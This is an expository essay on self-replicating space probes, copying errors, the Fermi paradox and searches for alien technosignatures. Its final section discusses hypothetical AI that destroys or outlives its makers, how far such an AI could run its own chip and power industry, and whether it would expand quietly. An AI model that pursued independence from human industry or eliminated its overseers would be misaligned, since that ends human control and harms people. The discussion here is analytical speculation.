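An interstellar probe has to arrive in working order before it can copy itself. Marinko considers voyages of tens of thousands of years, but the longest-running machines in space, the Voyager probes, have operated for only about 50. Over much longer periods, a probe and its repair equipment both age as radiation damages materials, atoms migrate through solder joints, and tin grows fine whiskers that can short out a circuit.

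Tolley suggested packing the probe in ice to protect it from radiation, but ice would not stop solder from degrading or metal whiskers from growing. A faster ship would have less time to age. Ellery assumes a tenth of the speed of light and about a century between stars. At that speed, a dust grain five thousandths of a millimetre across hits with about 450 joules, comparable to a pistol bullet, so the ship needs shielding. The small probe would not face such long flights or such fast impacts. Its flights between asteroids would take years, well within the time Voyager has kept working, although its drill and printer would suffer much more wear than anything on Voyager.

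Probes could also decay through copying errors, which Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares with errors in living cells. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which are partly made of protein themselves, so existing ribosomes help to make new ones. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level. Living cells normally stay above that accuracy, but Kowald thinks that probes would fall below it.

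He illustrates this with a toy model. The quality $S$ of a probe after $n$ generations, and the time $T$ that it takes to make a copy, are

$$S(n)=q^n, \qquad T(n)=\frac{k}{S(n)-S_d}$$

Here $q$ is the share of quality that survives each copying, $S_d$ is the level at which copying stops, and $k$ sets the speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality ($q=0.95$), that copying stops at 10%, and that the first copies take about 500 years. Quality falls to that limit after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100, and they never get past 225 light years.

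The 5% loss is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A lineage crossing 100,000 light years in steps of 5 needs 20,000 generations, so in this model each generation could lose only about 0.012% if the lineage is to complete the crossing. Kowald grants that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid the problem, but he argues that nobody would want to build it, because quality control takes time and extra machinery, and builders with finite lives want results from nearby stars soon. His objection therefore depends more on what every civilization would choose than on engineering limits.

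Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as one likes. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that a computer can detect and repair damage. The simplest stores everything three times, and the computer uses the version that most copies share. The Golay code uses less memory, storing 12 bits of information in 23, and can repair any three errors among them. Engineers can also nest one code inside another, which reduces errors further but takes more memory. Ellery and Eiben originally proposed this to stop self-replicating machines from evolving out of control.

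Error-correcting codes would protect the blueprint, but Kowald had already set that problem aside. The errors he describes come from imprecise cutting, welding and assembly, and build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

A better answer is for the probe to measure each new part against the blueprint and reject bad ones, so that errors in the parent need not pass to the offspring. Machinists already make parts that are more accurate than the tools they started with. For example, they can produce three very flat plates by grinding them against one another in turn, without having a flat plate to start from. Codes also help by keeping the target dimensions from drifting. However, every probe has to carry, and eventually copy, precise measuring equipment.

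Ellery also suggests that probes could fill the Galaxy in only 24 generations, leaving little time for copying errors to build up. If each probe made two offspring and all the parents kept working, 24 generations would produce about 424 billion probes. But at a tenth of light speed, 24 hops of a century each would cover only 240 light years. Crossing the Galaxy in 24 generations would take hops of about 4,000 light years, each lasting some 40,000 years. Fewer generations would reduce copying errors, but the probes would have to survive the long voyages that worry Marinko.

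Marinko's readers also cited life as proof that self-replication works. Marinko answered that cells succeed by tolerating errors, losing most of their offspring and taking billions of years, whereas a probe has to build specified parts on a schedule. Life shows that full closure is physically possible, but it offers little guidance on how to achieve it with metal and chips.

Copying errors pose little threat to the small probe. If the first probe makes every copy itself, there is only one generation of copies. If the copies also make copies, a fleet of sixteen takes four generations of doubling, and even at Kowald's 5% loss per generation the last probes would keep 81% of the original quality. Copying errors would not affect the chips, which would come new from Earth.

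### How close the technology is

Borgue and Hein's ten-year timeline ends in 2030. By 2026, engineers had separately demonstrated two of the main steps in printing a probe from an asteroid. The first is printing with meteorite metal. Borgue and Hein cite an object that the company Planetary Resources printed on Earth in 2016 from powdered meteorite metal. The second is printing metal in orbit, which has been done on the International Space Station. The station's printer melts steel wire with a laser, however, so it doesn't test whether metal clay will flow, harden and keep its shape in weightlessness.

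Asteroid mining is further from what the design needs. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams of asteroid material in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams in 2023. Neither spacecraft tried to process what it collected. One copy of the Borgue–Hein probe needs 47 kg of finished parts, nearly 400 times the mass of the two samples combined. AstroForge lost contact with its first asteroid probe, Odin, soon after launch in 2025.

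The schedule is now very tight even for launching a probe. NASA selected OSIRIS-REx in 2011 and launched it in 2016, and that spacecraft only had to collect a sample and return it to Earth. A replicating probe funded at the end of 2026 that took as long to prepare would launch in late 2031.

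## What feasible probes would imply for the Fermi paradox, SETI and expansionist AI

Borgue and Hein credit their half-million-year estimate for spreading probes across the Galaxy to a 2007 simulation by Rasmus Bjørk, apparently by mistake. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) reports that Bjørk's probes did not replicate and needed around 100 million years, travelling at a tenth of light speed. Borgue and Hein's design does not depend on the estimate, and they draw no conclusion about aliens from it.

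### From human progress to absent aliens

Ellery argues that the lack of probes here suggests that no other technological species exists. He reasons on Copernican grounds that any such species would build replicators, and that one species could fill the Galaxy with them in about a million years.

His count of the probes needs some correction. He calculates

$$N=\sum_{i=1}^{24}(1+2)^i\approx 424\text{ billion}$$

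Because parents keep working alongside their two offspring, the population triples with each generation. But the sum adds the populations of successive generations, so it counts surviving probes repeatedly. The population after 24 generations is only the last term, $3^{24}$, or 282 billion. If each probe built two offspring once and then stopped, the total would be only about 34 million.

The correction does little damage, because 282 billion is still roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy. Twenty-four generations of short hops wouldn't cross it, however. Barlow assumes hops of up to 100 light years and expects about 1,000 generations. He gives the speed of the advancing front as

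$$v_{\text{front}}=\frac{h}{T+h/v}$$

where $h$ is the length of a hop, $v$ is the speed of a probe and $T$ is the time between its arrival and the launch of its offspring. With hops of 100 light years, 1% of light speed and 1,000 years for copying, the front moves at 91% of the probes' own speed and crosses the Galaxy in about 11 million years. At a tenth of light speed with hops of only 5 light years, the same copying time would stretch the crossing to 21 million years. Either is a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age, so Ellery's argument doesn't depend on getting these details right.

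The inference from humans to other species is weaker. Barlow warns that we can't use the Copernican principle to infer how common civilizations are, since even if they arose in only one galaxy in a billion, each would still find itself in a galaxy. Ellery makes a more modest claim about what technological species would do if they existed. But his only example is humans, who haven't yet built a replicator. He also assumes that humans are typical, yet concludes that we are alone. The same assumption could equally support the conclusion that species like ours usually advance about as far as we have and no further.

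Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites Borgue and Hein's design alongside Ellery's work as a sign that self-propagating technology is a plausible extrapolation of our own. The design supports that only weakly. The argument requires a probe that does without sunlight, supervisors and chips from Earth, keeps working for centuries or millennia, and travels far faster. The resistojets on Borgue and Hein's probe can change its speed by at most 160 metres per second, while even 1% of light speed is 3,000 kilometres per second. Flying their probe would usefully show that a machine can mine and print in near-weightlessness, but it would solve none of these problems.

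### Prudent civilizations

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman argued in 1983 that even if full replicators were feasible, a prudent civilization wouldn't build them, because they could run out of control and overrun the Galaxy. They also disputed Hart and Tipler's expansion rates and the assumption that colonies would last for millions of years, as Williams (2026) recounts in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*.

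The usual objection to explaining the silence by prudence is that a single imprudent civilization could still launch replicators. Kipping notes that Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the silence that assume every civilization behaves alike. The objection grows stronger with the number of civilizations. If each has a 1% chance of launching replicators and they decide independently, ten civilizations will all abstain about 90% of the time, but a thousand will all abstain only about once in 23,000 cases. Prudence could therefore plausibly explain the silence if there are only a handful of civilizations, but not if there are many, unless something pushes them all towards the same choice.

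A prudent civilization could also build replicators and restrain them. Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, describes a copy limit modelled on that of living cells, with a counter that runs down and then degrades the machine's memory. Barlow would control the probes from Earth. Every century the nearest colonies would ask Earth whether to continue, and after 1,000 years without a positive answer they would signal the others to stop building probes. He is not very worried about mutation, because exploring the Galaxy would take about 400 billion replications, far fewer than the $10^{16}$ or so cell divisions in a human lifetime.

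Probes that stop when their makers die out would not necessarily fill the Galaxy, but they would leave remains. If one probe-sending civilization arose in the Galaxy every million years, and each kept its probes spreading at 1% of light speed for a million years, each would explore only about 4% of the Galaxy's disc. The Solar System would still have had around 180 visits since it formed, nearly all of them very long ago.

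### Looking for traces in the Solar System

SETI has mostly meant listening for radio signals. Ellery would rather look for technosignatures on nearby asteroids and the Moon. In 2022 he worked through the chemistry of an asteroid factory to find out what waste it would leave. He concluded that it would leave very little, because a replicator has to recycle nearly everything. The main exception is a clay called montmorillonite, which forms along with useful silica when the factory treats augite, a silicate mineral, with hydrochloric acid. The factory could use this clay in drilling mud but wouldn't consume it, so large deposits might remain.

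However, asteroids also have natural clay, which OSIRIS-REx detected on Bennu. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, concludes that asteroid processing would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. The size of any trace would depend on the machine. The Borgue–Hein probe would remove tens of kilograms of metal per copy, too little to notice. Freitas's REPRO factory would mine 60 billion tonnes of ore, or roughly 20 cubic kilometres of rock, for each starship.

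Ellery now thinks the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base. Visitors could have built nuclear reactors there from lunar materials, similar to Britain's early Magnox reactors, which ran on unenriched uranium. These would have left unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. Isotopic traces can last, as geologists showed by identifying a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon nearly two billion years after it shut down. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the resources it took, perhaps a universal constructor, where only a technologically capable species could find it. Unlike the isotope test, which requires only that someone ran a reactor there, this idea depends on a guess about alien motives.

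Searches have covered little of this. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, and nobody has found an artefact in its images. At that resolution, the body of a Borgue–Hein probe would span only a pixel or two, though its solar panels would cover about 70 pixels if still intact and spread out. Small impacts churn the lunar surface over millions of years, and lava tubes remain unexplored. Checking isotope ratios properly requires samples, and missions have brought these back from only about a dozen places on the Moon.

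Ellery cites an estimate that about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids are candidates, and that spotting human-sized objects on them would take images at 10 centimetres per pixel. Spacecraft have photographed only a handful of asteroids that closely. Astronomers have also looked for objects near two of the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where a probe would need little propulsion to stay in orbit, and found none bright enough for their search to detect.

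Ellery tentatively treats this absence of evidence as evidence that no probes came. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the searches were to find a probe if one was there. If that chance was 5%, finding nothing lowers the odds of a past visit by only 5%.

### Other galaxies

Expansion that destroys habitable worlds would be much harder to overlook, since we wouldn't be here. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, studies this case for the whole universe. He calls a galaxy "infected" once some self-spreading technology has changed it so much that it no longer produces observers like us. His model has three parameters:

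- $\lambda$, the rate at which each galaxy produces new sources of infection;
- $u$, the speed at which an infection spreads;
- $t_s$, the earliest time at which sources can appear.

The infected fraction of galaxies at time $t$ is

$$f=1-\exp\left[-\lambda(t-t_s)-\frac{4\pi}{3}\lambda n u^3\int_{t_s}^{t}\left(\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{dt''}{a(t'')}\right)^3dt'\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers sources that arise in the galaxy. The second covers sources elsewhere whose infections have had time to arrive, where $n$ is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The scale factor $a$ describes the expansion of the universe, which slows the infection's spread between galaxies.

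Rocky planets existed by about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, so Kipping cautiously sets the start time at 7.3 billion years. He also tries an earlier start of 4.5 billion years, since rocky planets may have formed sooner and life elsewhere may have evolved faster.

| Speed of spread | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Sources that half-fill the universe by today |
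|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1 of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

In the first case, the average source has had time to reach about 170,000 galaxies. Filling 99.9% of the universe takes only ten times as many sources as filling half. Kipping told Williams that he had expected cosmic expansion to isolate most galaxies and was surprised that a tenth of light speed was enough.

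These numbers do not cover probes that explore and leave habitable planets alone. They also depend on the assumption that something can cross between galaxies and keep spreading. At a tenth of light speed, the trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes 25 million years, so ageing is a far worse problem than it is between stars. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real device could survive interstellar travel and avoid degrading with each copy. If anything, our existence is weak evidence that such devices are hard to build.

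It is weak partly because of observer selection. If infected galaxies contain no observers, then all observers find themselves in uninfected ones, however rare those are. Kipping considers two rules for reasoning about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and our presence in an uninfected galaxy then tells us almost nothing about $f$. The self-indication assumption also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If observers arise in proportion to $\lambda$, this gives each value of $\lambda$ a weight proportional to

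$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $k$ stands for everything in the exponent except $\lambda$. The weight peaks when 63% of galaxies are infected. Kipping presents this as a heuristic, and philosophers don't agree on which rule is right. But it means that our existence doesn't straightforwardly show that infections are rare.

Kipping thinks it looks like fine-tuning that the spawn rate must be as low as about $10^{-20}$ per star per billion years to keep the universe mostly uninfected. A more mundane explanation is that technological civilizations are extremely rare. Anders Sandberg, describing his work with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, says that even optimistic published estimates leave a large probability of little or no alien life once their uncertainty is included, which would make the silence much less of a paradox.

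### AI that outlives its makers

Some people explain the silence by suggesting that AI destroys civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a version by the astronomer Michael Garrett, who proposes that advanced AI might be the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops most planets from producing a civilization that spreads. The objection is that the AI itself could spread:

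1. Suppose that many civilizations have arisen and that AI destroyed most of them.
2. In at least some cases, the AI survived its makers.
3. A surviving AI could build replicating probes.
4. At least one such AI would have spread through space.
5. It would have had time to reach us, and we would have noticed.
6. We have noticed nothing.
7. Therefore destruction by AI doesn't explain the silence by itself. Something must also have destroyed the AI, kept it at home or hidden it from us.

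The second premise may not hold, because an AI also depends on "vitamins", parts it cannot make itself. It runs on chips from factories that depend on people, power stations and mines. If it destroyed its makers before it could run this industry without them, it would fail when its hardware wore out. Such an early catastrophe could explain the silence. If the AI could already maintain and expand its own industry, Garrett's explanation would not be enough on its own.

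The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio offer a reason to reject the fourth premise. In their Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they suggest that machines may soon replace biological intelligence and that this could explain the silence. They think machines would not evolve by natural selection, so they would have no need to be aggressive or expansionist.

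One objection is that selection would act on any machines that copy themselves with variations. Lineages that spread would come to outnumber those that stayed put, and the light-speed limit would make it hard to keep distant copies identical. This is plausible once expansion has begun, but it doesn't show that expansion will begin, because selection needs a population and a single AI that never copies itself isn't part of one. Good error correction could also slow any drift in its goals.

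The better objection to Rees and Livio is that "need not expand" is too weak, because explaining the silence of many AIs requires that none of them expanded. It would also be odd for an AI ambitious enough to eliminate its makers to have no use for anything beyond their planet, although an AI might destroy them by accident or for some narrow purpose.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that AI would expand, but quietly. The astronomer Sergey Popov thinks a rational AI would give up galactic expansion if its main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that it would still want backups in other star systems in case of disaster at home. He calculates that a 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much sunlight as falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. He expects small,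 mostly dormant probes that copy themselves under strict limits.

Ten kilograms seems far too little for a machine that has to make more probes at its destination. Even the Borgue–Hein probe, at 70 kg, can't make its own electronics. But a heavier seed wouldn't undermine the argument. Freitas's 443-tonne seed, moving at the same speed, would have about 550 terawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly 2% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Launching and braking it would take more energy, but a civilization with large industries in space could probably supply it.

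Closure is a bigger problem. Ivliev says partial replication would be enough if combined with local repair, spare parts and new launches from mature outposts. But some of those outposts would still need full closure for the network to keep growing over millions of years. He estimates very roughly that humanity is 50 to 200 years from being able to run a self-extending industry in space.

Ivliev infers from the lack of visible probes that no old civilization within reach of us got that far. He acknowledges three alternatives: such civilizations expanded very sparsely, their probes are here but below our detection limits, or ethical or social constraints stopped all of them. He prefers his own explanation because it doesn't require universal restraint or secrecy. But the quieter the expansion he assumes, the less we can infer from not seeing it, and the searches that could find a small dormant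 probe have barely begun.

Very aggressive AI could also be hard to observe. A commenter on *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* imagines probes that kill everything they reach, so the only surviving observers see an empty sky. The commenter points out that without faster-than-light travel, some species would see the probes before they arrived. A visible expansion that started a million light years away and moved at a tenth of light speed would be in view for 9 million years before it arrived. At 99% of light speed, it would be in view for only about 10,000 years. Silence is therefore better evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion than against fast expansion.

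All this limits what we can infer from the silence about AI built on Earth. Suppose that $N$ other civilizations built advanced AI early enough and near enough for us to have noticed if it expanded. If their outcomes were independent, seeing nothing would imply, with 95% confidence, that no more than about $3/N$ of such AIs expand conspicuously. That limit is 0.3% for a thousand civilizations, but for two, $3/N$ is greater than 1 and rules nothing out. Sandberg and his colleagues give good reason to think that $N$ may be zero.

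Even a thousand silent civilizations wouldn't show that AI is safe for its makers, because their AI could have killed them and then broken down, stayed at home or spread too quietly for us to see. A better way to judge whether an AI on Earth could survive without people is to ask how much of the industry behind its chips and power it could run itself, which engineers can investigate without knowing anything about aliens.
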